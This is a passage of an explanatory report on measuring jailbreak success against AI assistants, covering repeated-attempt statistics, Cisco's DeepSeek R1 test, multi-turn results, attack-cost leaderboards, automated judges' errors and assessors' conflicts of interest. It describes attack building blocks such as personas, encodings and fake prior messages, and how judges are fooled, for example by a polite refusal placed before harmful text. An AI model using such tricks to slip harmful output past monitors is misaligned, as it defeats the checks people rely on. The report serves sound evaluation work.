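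The second re-examination was of a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, who gave each method about 50 tries but the unmodified prompts only one. Chouldechova's team sent each unmodified prompt 50 times to the smaller Llama 2 chat model, at a very random setting, and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the result suggests it is reasonable to ask any assessor with a proprietary attack engine how the engine compares with sending the same prompt 50 times.

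Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for "political activities", which OpenAI's rules restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's ten prompts against the policy probably in force at the time. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many of the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write talking points for a speech, without giving enough detail for it to do the forbidden thing. A high success rate on such prompts mostly shows that the model will talk about politics.

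Running the prompts with no attack is a quick check that would have caught this. Promptfoo recommends it because a high success rate at that stage points to a fault in the prompts or the scoring. In Chu and colleagues' study, between 31% and 52% of the unmodified prompts succeeded at the first attempt, depending on the model. A low success rate can also mislead, because an assistant that refuses everything scores zero but is useless to the retailer's customers. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore wants the test to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

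### Cisco's 100% for DeepSeek R1

These errors come from academic papers, but companies publish such rates too. In January 2025, while the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was in the headlines, Cisco announced that its researchers had attacked it with a 100% success rate. They had drawn 50 prompts at random from HarmBench's 400 and run an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each. According to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, OpenAI's o1 had a rate of 26% in the same test, and the four other models ranged from 36% to 96%.

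Fifty prompts were enough for the headline figure. If R1's true rate on HarmBench had been 93%, the chance of 50 successes out of 50 would have been only about 2.7%, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 100%. For o1, where 26% means 13 prompts out of 50, the interval runs from about 16% to 40%, so chance can't explain the gap between the two models.

But it could easily explain the gap between R1 and the runner-up. The runner-up's rate of 96% is 48 out of 50 prompts, two fewer than R1. Anyone who concluded from the coverage that R1 was uniquely weak was relying on a difference of two prompts.

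The harder question is what the 100% is a rate of. The four choices help here.

Cisco counted an attack as successful when it found a jailbreak for a behaviour. It detected refusals automatically, and people checked the results. Cisco says R1 gave an "affirmative answer" to every prompt, which does not show how useful the answers would have been to a criminal.

The goals came from HarmBench and include cybercrime, chemical weapons, copyright violations and harassment, all covered by one percentage. The 50 prompts were drawn at random, so they are a fair sample of HarmBench, but not necessarily of what people would ask the retailer's assistant or of what would hurt the retailer.

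Cisco set the models to temperature 0, the least random setting, which it calls the most conservative. It tested the models alone, without a retailer's system prompt, filters or payment software. Cisco generated the attacks with its own algorithm, which the company says goes beyond its earlier published method.

The announcement defines the rate as the percentage of behaviours "for which jailbreaks were found", but does not give the number of attempts. This omission matters most because a model that gives way to the first prompt and one that gives way only to the two-hundredth would both score 100%.

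According to the announcement, the whole assessment cost less than $50, so the 50 jailbreaks of R1 cost less than a dollar each on average. This figure is more useful to a buyer than the headline because it puts an upper limit on how hard R1 was to break. The same figure for each of the other models would have made it more useful still.

A company choosing a model in early 2025 could fairly have concluded that R1 had almost no resistance of its own to a cheap automated attack and that o1 had a good deal more. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's inexpensive training methods may have compromised the model's safety. The test can't establish this, because it compared finished models that differed in many ways, and DeepSeek may just have put little work into refusals. Cisco also recommended that companies use third-party guardrails, which it has an interest in recommending because it sells AI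 security. The test included no guardrails, so it provides no evidence that they would have helped.

### One message or a whole conversation

Sixteen months later Cisco published a much larger study and a more cautious view of its own favourite number. *Proprietary Problems* warns that the success rate for single messages "may be an insufficient basis" for decisions about safety and security. The researchers sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 commercial models, and also ran 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns of conversation. Here are some of the results:

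| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

For eight of the 15 models, the attack success rates for single messages and for conversations were more than 15 percentage points apart. GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 in conversation, but a buyer who looked only at single messages would see almost no difference between them. Nova 2 Lite was among the four worst models on single messages and the best in conversation. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its rate in conversation, and a customer of a company that uses Grok would have no way of knowing which mode the company had chosen.

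The change in ranking is solid evidence that one rate can't substitute for the other. The size of each gap is harder to interpret. An attacker who has several turns can always stop after the first, so if the two tests had used the same goals and opening messages, no model should have done better in conversation. Yet all three of Amazon's Nova models did, by 26 to 35 points. Something besides the number of turns must have differed between the tests, most likely the prompts. By Chouldechova's standard, the results support the conclusion that GPT-5.4 did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in this conversation test, but not that GPT-5.4 is nine times as vulnerable in conversation.

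Cisco acknowledges other limits. Its staff chose the prompts partly because they were known to work, so the rates do not indicate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The study covers the models, not the products companies build with them. In the breakdown by content type, most figures for a single model are based on five attacks, so one more or one fewer success changes the figure by 20 percentage points.

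### Measuring effort and reliability

Several researchers and vendors would rather report how much work an attack takes. The simplest way is to count attempts. Promptfoo recommends reporting the rate and its K along with the median number of attempts before the first success, the number within which 95% of successes came, and the cost of each success. The retailer would learn much more from "half of the successful attacks needed more than 40 attempts" than from "80%". Unlike the rate, these figures also show whether a tool stops as soon as it succeeds or always uses up its budget.

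Another option is to count how often the same attack works again. If an attack succeeds on half its tries, the chance that at least one of ten tries works is 99.9%, and the chance that all ten work is 0.1%. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose the stricter rule, counting a jailbreak only if all k checks come back as harmful. Moving from one check to ten cut the success rates in their tests by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for one attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%.

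That drop disappeared when the researchers switched off the randomness in the judge, so it came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts on borderline answers, not from attacks that had stopped working. In their other experiment, which is closer to what a client would want, they sent each candidate jailbreak ten times during the search and kept only those that worked every time. These prompts later scored 12 to 30 points higher on the strict rule than prompts that had needed to work only once. The experiments used open models and small sets of prompts, in places only ten, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial products.

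The right rule for the retailer depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants one fraudulent refund needs only one success, so "any of K" is the right count. Repeatability matters more if the attacker wants to sell the method, because it has to work for other people. Developers who have to reproduce a fault before they can fix it also need an attack that works more than once.

The dollar costs on FAR.AI's leaderboard combine effort and reliability. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks, such as personas, encodings and fake earlier messages, and assembled them into 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert. They first tested each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five fields. If a combination worked on at least half the requests in a field, they tested it on 24 new ones, again with a pass mark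 of half. Combinations that passed both rounds then had to work on at least 75% of the field's full set of 72 requests.

To turn this into money, the researchers imagine an attacker who works through combinations in random order, tests each on a few requests, and pays for a thorough check of about 100 requests only when a combination looks promising. The expected cost is roughly

price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination,

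with a correction so that ten versions of the same trick don't count as ten separate weaknesses. If an attempt costs two cents, one combination in 100 works, and the attacker spends 17.5 attempts on each, the bill comes to $35. (These figures are invented.)

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method of calculation. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber field as $24, which is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues put it at $206 for an attacker who screens first and $954 for one who checks every combination thoroughly. The order of the models stayed the same whichever method they used, with Grok 4.5 cheapest to break, Gemini 3.1 Pro next, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol unbroken. The ranking therefore deserves more trust than the costs, which also assume that the attacker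 has FAR.AI's software.

The figure of about $14,000 for the two unbroken models is a statistical lower bound. It depends on how much FAR.AI tested and would rise if further attacks also failed, so it can't show which of the two is stronger. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and these attacks tend to be the most effective against well-defended models.

The announcement makes one claim that is stronger than the technical report supports. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, a jailbreak counts towards that figure if it is reliable in any one of the five fields, and no jailbreak was reliable in biology against any of the four models.

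FAR.AI's results also show how much the attacker's skill matters. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random combinations (1.8%) were reliable, compared with 231 of the expert's 500 (46%). An assessor could report either percentage as the success rate of its attacks on Gemini, so the client would need to know whether an expert had chosen the combinations.

### Tracking one product over time

Practitioners can reasonably reply that the retailer may only want to know whether this month's version of its assistant is better than last month's, not how it compares with anyone else's. A crude rate is enough for that, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy will still show weight loss.

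The reply holds as long as only the product changes. The goals, success criterion, judge and its version, attack software, number of tries, entry point and user permissions must all stay the same. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that follows this principle by measuring a system's safety with and without an attack, using the same criteria both times.

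Commercial tools make it hard to compare rates over time because vendors keep adding attacks. If the retailer's rate rises from 8% in January to 11% in June, the assistant may have become more vulnerable or the scanner may have improved. The retailer can find out which by keeping a copy of the January assistant and running the June scanner on both versions, provided the developer still offers the old model.

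Repeating an identical test can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that ends up in the training data of a system's next version, after which a better score no longer indicates a better system. The retailer's contractor could produce the same effect in good faith by blocking the 400 successful prompts from the January report one by one. The success rate on those prompts would fall to zero, but slightly reworded versions would still work. The old prompts remain useful for checking that a repaired fault hasn't come back. To see whether the assistant has improved more generally, the assessor needs a second set of goals and attacks, of the same kind and difficulty, that the contractor has never seen.

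The retailer also needs to know how large a change matters. Cisco suggests holding back a new release if the success rate for any of the three most effective techniques, or the three weakest types of content, rises by more than three percentage points. It chose three points because the widest margin of error for any model in its study was 2.11 points. But that margin applies to all 2,006 prompts together, and any one technique accounts for only some of them. With 200 prompts and a rate of 30%, the margin is over six points either way, so a three-point rise would often occur by chance. Comparing the two versions goal by goal, to see which goals changed from safe to broken, is less affected by chance than comparing the totals.

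A trend in the attack success rate doesn't show whether the product is good enough. If the rate per attempt falls from 8% to 5%, the assistant has improved, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at the same goal still has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

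## Who decides that an attack succeeded

In most automated tests, a program decides whether each attack succeeded, and the success rate is calculated from its verdicts. If a report lists 400 forbidden answers from the retailer's assistant, a program probably checked 5,000 answers and marked those 400, and perhaps no person has read any of them. If the program marked some of them wrongly, the retailer will pay its contractor to fix faults that don't exist. The retailer also won't hear about any harmful answer that the program missed among the other 4,600.

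Some attacks are easy to judge. The payment log shows whether a refund went out, and if the attacker plants a document with an instruction to use a certain code word, a text search shows whether the assistant used it. Judging is harder when success depends on what an answer means, as it does for nearly every finding in a report that covers only jailbreaks.

### Three kinds of judge

The cheapest judges match text. Many look for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", and count the attack as a success if they find none. In an example from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), a model was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, but it warned parents to keep detergent away from children. The warning contained no stock refusal, so a text matcher scored it as a jailbreak.

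Text matchers also miss successes. Brokman and colleagues describe a response in which the model adopted a role and said it was willing to make unethical content. Giskard's matcher classified the response as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical". One of Garak's matchers searched for "ANTI-DAN:", the name of a character in the attack, and missed a success because the model had left out the colon.

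A trained classifier is a model that developers have fine-tuned on labelled answers for this one task. A widely used one comes with HarmBench, the collection of requests that Cisco used on DeepSeek R1. This classifier takes a description of the forbidden behaviour and an answer, and returns yes or no. It works best on answers like those in its training data, but some attacks produce garbled text that looks different. Some researchers reuse content-moderation filters as judges, but those filters weren't built to detect whether an attack succeeded. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that an answer can be toxic without being useful to the person who asked, and that harmful answers can be polite.

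The most flexible judge is a general chat model with a rubric, a written set of instructions on what counts as success. The retailer's assessor could write a rubric that covers invented discounts as well as keyloggers. But the model may apply the rubric too literally, or score an answer by its tone instead of its content. In another case from Davis and colleagues, the request was for ways to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without detection. The answer began with "Certainly" and then explained how to investigate a hacked wallet, and the judge counted the attack as a success. In a case from Brokman and colleagues, the attacker asked for two answers, one normal and one jailbroken. The judge's output mentioned the harmful advice in the jailbroken answer, but classified the attack as a failure because the normal one was a refusal.

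Some rubrics split the decision into smaller ones. StrongREJECT first checks whether the model refused, then rates how specific and convincing the answer was. JADES breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

The *true positive rate* (TPR), also called recall, is the share of truly successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes by mistake. Suppose a fraction α of all the answers is truly harmful. The judge correctly flags a share TPR of these, which makes TPR × α of all the answers. It also wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless remainder, which adds FPR × (1 − α). For single attempts, therefore,

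expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look worse. In their example, both systems truly fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, yet one scores 46% and the other 60%. Those figures imply the following for every 100 answers:

| | System A | System B |
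|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

A buyer would choose System A, although neither is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases of uneven error. Two judges often mistook a safe style of response from an older Claude model for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that append strings of nonsense may also make a model ramble, and judges sometimes mistake the rambling for compliance.

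False positives distort the results most when the product is fairly secure. Suppose the retailer's assistant gives a harmful answer to 2% of 5,000 attack prompts, and the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%. The judge flags 95 of the 100 harmful answers and 490 of the 4,900 harmless ones. The report therefore lists 585 successful attacks, a rate of 11.7%, but only 95 of them are real. The judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, is about 16%.

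If the contractor then halved the true rate to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 11.7% to 10.9%. Even if no attacks succeeded, the expected reported rate with this judge would still be 10%.

Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives matter more if one flagged answer is enough to count a goal as reached. With 392 independent tries per goal, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would count 98% of goals as reached, even if the product never gave a harmful answer.

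### Errors in scanners' own judges

Brokman and colleagues were the first to measure these errors across several scanners. In 2024 they ran the four scanners against four models, using about 5,000 attack prompts, and labelled over 1,000 of the answers by hand. All four scanners made notable errors. Garak had the highest error rate, misclassifying up to 37% of attacks, while Giskard and PyRIT, which relied more on model judges, did better. The researchers suggested that a scanner shouldn't qualify to test for a type of attack if its judge falls below a set accuracy on that type.

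Those versions are now two years old, but text matching is still common. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) found that 82% of the judges built into a later version of Garak work by fixed rules. They ran up to 100 prompts from each of 25 attack categories three times against three models and collected about 23,000 answers. Garak's own judge and Grok 4.1, using a general rubric, each assessed every answer. Their verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in the "Misleading" category.

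Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right, so Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference for the 22 unstable categories. Measured against it, Garak's judges were right 72% of the time and Grok 89%. Grok and GPT-5.2 may make the same mistakes, however, which would inflate Grok's score. As a check, the first author labelled 200 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. If the reference is wrong about 7% of answers, Grok's true accuracy could be as low as 82% and Garak's as high as 79%. Grok would still be more accurate, but its lead could be much smaller than the measured 17 points.

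The paper's claim that scores can vary by up to ±33% is also a worst case. For each category, the researchers used the share of answers on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed as the margin on either side of the success rate. The rate would be off by that much only if every disagreement went in the same direction.

Better judging was cheap. A scan cost about $15, and having Grok judge every category added $5.25. Replacing only the few judges where switching to Grok helped most raised accuracy from 72% to about 82% for an extra 15 cents. Garak's own judges were better than Grok in four of the 22 categories, including one that tests whether a model will repeat existing text, where the tester is looking for an exact match. A client can reasonably ask why an assessor uses Garak's default judges throughout, since doing so saves very little money.

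### Why one study found judges near chance

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Leo Schwinn and colleagues concluded that judges of jailbreaks perform only slightly better than a coin toss. They ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People then rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant), with 3 or above counting as harmful. The team rated 2,370 of these and hired labellers for the rest. It reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' ratings and agreed with 95%.

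The researchers then tested four judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50%. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's. Making the judges stricter or more lenient didn't help, because they gave harmful answers barely higher scores than harmless ones.

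The result depends on which answers the team chose to label. It labelled only those that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because reading thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. That removed nearly all the easy cases. Suppose a judge correctly labels 800 plain refusals and guesses on 200 doubtful answers. Its accuracy is 90% overall but 50% on the doubtful answers.

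Other evidence fits this explanation. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested the same HarmBench classifier on 596 answers without that filter and found it 90% accurate. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3, another of the four judges, agreed with two human raters on 92 of 97 answers (94.8%). In all five of its mistakes, it classified a safe answer as a successful attack.

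*A Coin Flip for Safety* also appears to contain an error. It describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also reports fewer answers at each step up the harm scale. If so, about four in five of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless. This precision of 22% comes from a demanding test in which one attack made up to 10,000 tries per request, giving false positives many chances to accumulate.

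The finding about doubtful answers is still useful to the retailer, because the 400 items in its report are all answers that some judge has flagged. An assessor may offer to check them again with a second automatic judge, but that check may be worth little, given the results of Schwinn and colleagues. Correcting for false positives can also change which attack looks strongest. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N, which keeps sending randomly altered versions of a request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction.

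However, a judge can do much better than chance on difficult answers. Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, one of which excluded refusals. On that set, JADES was 95.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful. Part of the difference from the near-chance results may be due to the answers, which all came from one commercial model, GPT-4o mini. Mu also used a newer general model, with 27 billion parameters, for the judges that needed one.

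Mu's figures also show why a buyer shouldn't accept accuracy alone. In the set without refusals, 257 of 330 attacks had failed, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been 78% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, another public test collection, was 85.5% accurate, but over a third of the answers it flagged were harmless.

### Judges that miss harmful answers

Critics of security assessments mostly complain about inflated numbers. For a company deciding whether to launch a product, a judge that misses harmful answers is at least as dangerous. Gao compared HarmBench's classifier with three general models on the 596 answers, taking the majority verdict of three people as correct:

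| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 90% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 57% |

The general models missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful answers. If the retailer's assessor had used the smallest one, the report would have listed few findings, almost all of them real, and the assistant would have looked safe.

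Gao then put a polite refusal in front of harmful answers that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The general models reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, while the classifier reversed fewer than 1%. Real products may well produce answers that apologize and then give the forbidden material. The refusal sentence also misled one of Gao's two human checkers in two of 80 cases.

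These were small open models, and Gao didn't tune the rubric, so the figures are weak evidence of how a large commercial model would do with a carefully written rubric. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench's developers had compiled the 596 answers to validate it.

The classifier's 84% precision wouldn't carry over to a more secure product either. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the 596 answers were harmful and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the rest. If 2% of answers were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would report an attack success rate of nearly 18%, and only about 11% of the answers it flagged would actually be harmful. The precision would probably be higher in practice, because a secure product gives many plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

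Two other papers from 2026 show that the choice of judge still matters with newer models. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges sort the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, harmful compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as harmful compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the judge. On a second set of 900 answers, the judge Llama 3.1 8B labelled none as compliant, yet its labels matched the reference judge's on 78% of the set. This was possible because the reference judge had labelled 72% of those answers as refusals.

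The harmful answers had mostly been labeled as evasions. The rubric described an evasion as an answer that retreats into fiction, general education or disclaimers without giving harmful detail. Many attacks ask for harmful detail in the form of a story or a history lesson, and the smaller judges seem to have judged the answers by their form. Without the three smallest judges, the highest rate was at most 2.8 times the lowest.

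As an easy check, Bin Safi suggests printing how many answers received each label. If a judge labels 180 answers evasive and none compliant, someone should read the evasive ones. The check needs a rubric with more than two labels, so it wouldn't work on a scanner that records only success or failure.

Davis and colleagues report an even wider range. When they changed only the model acting as judge, the success rate of one attack went from 6% to 88%. But the judge also guided the attack as it ran, so each figure comes from a separate run, and the 82-point gap reflects differences in the attack as well as in the scoring. Buyers of automated tools may have the same problem, since some tools use the judge's verdict to decide what to try next.

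In their alternative, a model reads only the answer and infers what request it would satisfy. A separate query produces five decoy requests that resemble the original but ask for something different. The judge then compares the inferred request with each decoy, and the attack counts as successful only if the inferred request matches the original better in most comparisons. This reduced the range for that attack from 82 points to 12, and the method almost never counted a refusal as a success. It did much worse on answers that had fulfilled the request, with an average error of 0.43 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Davis and colleagues tested the method only with judges of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they warn against using it alone to certify that a model is safe.

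*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge, in live use on agents that handle transactions, that caught only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. If such a judge finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be almost anything. The retailer should therefore be wary of a clean result from an automatic judge that nobody has tested on refund conversations.

### Checking and correcting the verdicts

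The most direct remedy is for a person to read the findings. At two minutes each, one person could read all 400 flagged answers in about 13 hours, which is practical in a paid assessment. An assessor who can't read them all should start with the serious ones, those that would lead the retailer to delay a launch or rebuild something. Reading flagged answers removes false alarms but doesn't find the harmful answers that the judge failed to flag.

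To estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed, someone has to read unflagged answers too. Suppose a reader samples 100 of the retailer's 400 flagged answers and finds 60 harmful, then samples 100 of the other 4,600 and finds two harmful. (These figures are invented.) Scaled up, these rates give an estimated 240 harmful answers among the flagged and 92 among the unflagged, or 6.6% of all 5,000. The estimate of 92 is very uncertain. Finding two in 100 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so the judge may have missed anywhere from about ten harmful answers to more than 300.

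Assessors can also measure and publish their judge's error rates, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard. Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score each answer for compliance, for relevance, and against a checklist of harmful details, and they counted an attack as successful only if the answer passed all three. They then labelled 600 attempts by hand. The judge's verdicts matched their labels on 89.0% of attempts, but it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because the team re-examined only the cases where the judge and the labeller disagreed, which could only raise the measured agreement.

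The error rates are public, so readers can work out how they affect the ranking. With these average error rates, a jailbreak that truly worked on 90% of a field's requests would score about 69%, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%. The judge can't miss that many successes for every attack, since FAR.AI found ten reliable biology jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, its failure to find any against the newer Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

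Gao recommends that researchers also report a corrected success rate, the raw rate multiplied by the judge's precision. In the earlier example, 11.7% × 16% gives 1.9%, close to the true 2%. The correction works there because the judge misses very little. When Qwen2.5-7B judged Gao's 596 answers, it flagged 8.4% of them, and multiplying by its precision gives 7.9%. The true share was 45%, so the correction moved the figure slightly further from the truth. Gao notes that the method can't correct for low recall.

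A fuller correction deals with both kinds of error by solving the earlier formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this estimator, which dates from 1978, with error rates taken from a set of human-labelled answers. In the example, the estimate is (11.7 − 10) / (95 − 10), or 2%, but it is sensitive to small errors in the inputs. If the judge's FPR were really 9%, the estimated true rate would be 3.1%, and if it were 11%, 0.8%. An assessor who estimated the FPR from 200 harmless answers would know it only to within about four percentage points, so the true rate could be anything from zero to about 6%.

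*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when the judge's true and false positive rates are close together. Error rates measured on one model apply to another only if the judge errs equally often on both, and Chouldechova and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it does. They want testers to report a judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack. The retailer should therefore ask for error rates measured on its own assistant's answers, not on a public benchmark.

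Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged answers are real, one flagged answer gives a 22% chance that the attacker reached the goal, and ten give a 92% chance, provided the judge's mistakes are independent. Often they won't be. For example, if the assistant always declines a certain request in words that the judge mistakes for compliance, all ten flagged answers could result from the same mistake. The researchers also offer a set of 41 requests on which judges average 70% accuracy, but an assessor who used only those would be choosing requests by how easy they are to score.

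Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it seems. On some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. When the other three were all wrong about an answer, one judge was right only 17% of the time, far less often than usual. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, its accuracy should hardly have changed. Erez and colleagues also tried a majority vote of three models, which was slightly less accurate than the best of the three alone.

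Human labels have limits too. Four volunteers labelled samples of Bin Safi's answers and marked 27% and 28% of the two sets as harmful compliance, compared with 16.5% and 15% for the reference judge on the same answers. When the reference judge had labelled an answer evasive, the volunteers agreed less than half the time.

One problem is that researchers define success differently. Schwinn's labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice. FAR.AI's labellers required specific, usable detail. A useless keylogger could therefore count as a success in the first study and a failure in the second. Bin Safi also had to decide how to classify an answer that explains how to protect card data when the question was how to steal it. Counting such answers as evasions instead of refusals changed the share of non-refusals by 8.9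 percentage points.

The retailer can settle questions like these with the assessor before the test, using a few sample answers. For the keylogger, they might agree that only working code counts. For an invented discount, the assistant's promise may be enough, because a customer could try to hold the company to it.

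## Assessors that also sell the remedy

The third complaint is about who does the measuring. Suppose the report with 400 forbidden answers ends with an offer to install a guardrail for an annual fee. If the retailer accepts, the company that measured the problem and recommended the fix will also judge, a few months later, whether the fix worked.

### Four ties

An assessor is independent of a result if it earns the same whatever the result is. Hardly any commercial assessors fully meet that standard, but their financial ties bias results in different directions.

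Some assessors also sell guardrails, so they gain if a client's first test goes badly and the second, after the purchase, goes well. F5 (2025), which sells application security, announced on 29 September 2025 that it had completed its purchase of the start-up CalypsoAI, and introduced two products, AI Red Team and AI Guardrails. F5 advertises the pair on Amazon's cloud marketplace as "a synergistic loop of testing and protection". Two weeks before F5's announcement, Check Point (2025) had agreed to buy Lakera, which also sells one product that attacks AI systems and another that protects them in live use. When both F5 products went on general sale in January 2026, F5 (2026) called itself the only vendor with a comprehensive end-to-end approach to the field, although Check Point had already advertised an "end-to-end AI security stack".

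Other companies have put together the same combination. CrowdStrike agreed to buy Pangea, which makes guardrails, on the same day as the Lakera deal (CrowdStrike, 2025). Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists another CrowdStrike deal, for the red-teaming company Dreadnode, that had not closed as of early November. It also lists new owners for two other red-teaming companies, Zscaler for SPLX and Anaconda for Enkrypt AI.

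An assessor may also belong to a company that develops models, which gains if its own models look strong and its rivals' look weak. Microsoft maintains the scanner PyRIT and Nvidia maintains Garak, and both companies develop models. OpenAI, another model developer, bought Promptfoo in 2026.

A third tie arises when a seller runs the benchmark that ranks its own product. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (September 2026), the developers of one guardrail benchmark it against 14 others. Their product caught 99.9% of the attacks in a Russian prompt-injection set, against 90.9% for a much larger competitor. On the English version of the same material, it caught 88% and the competitor 90%. The developers disclose that at least 27.1% of the Russian set overlaps with their training data. This disclosure is better practice than most because it lets readers discount the 99.9%, but it appears in a note under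 the table, where they may miss it.

The company being assessed usually pays the assessor. An assessor who hopes for repeat business may soften its findings, or may find just enough to justify another contract. Nuvrix's two-week package, for example, ends with a proposal for continuing work. Assessors who work on a client's premises also depend on its cooperation. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which are useful whoever pays because of that dependence.

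### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo, whose developers warned that success rates are hard to compare, makes red-teaming software. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying the company and would build automated security testing into Frontier, its platform for building and running AI agents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* puts the company's reported valuation in July 2025 at $86 million. OpenAI did not disclose the purchase price.

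Promptfoo had a staff of 23 but many users. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have tried the software, 130,000 use it each month, and its users include teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. By November, Agent Security Index described the company as part of OpenAI.

The software tests models from many developers, so OpenAI's models now compete with their rivals in tests that run on OpenAI's software. OpenAI could gain from this without falsifying anything, because whoever maintains the tool decides which attacks it includes, which judge it uses by default, and how quickly it adds new attacks on each developer's models. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some judges misclassified an older Claude model's safe answers as harmful because of their style. A default judge that suited OpenAI's style would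 raise the measured success rate of attacks on every rival's models, even if nobody intended it.

Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the software open source and to continue supporting models from a range of developers. The open-source version was still getting new releases in late October 2026. Anyone can therefore read the code and substitute another judge, though outsiders can't see which attacks OpenAI considered and left out. None of this is evidence that OpenAI has biased a comparison.

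OpenAI has also steered more developers towards Promptfoo by recommending it as the replacement for Evals, its own hosted testing service, which it plans to close on 30 November 2026 (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*). A company that takes this advice and builds on Frontier will get its model, agent platform and security test from one supplier. Having one supplier hardly matters for tracking one agent over time on the same model, but it does matter if the company is deciding whether to switch to a rival's model.

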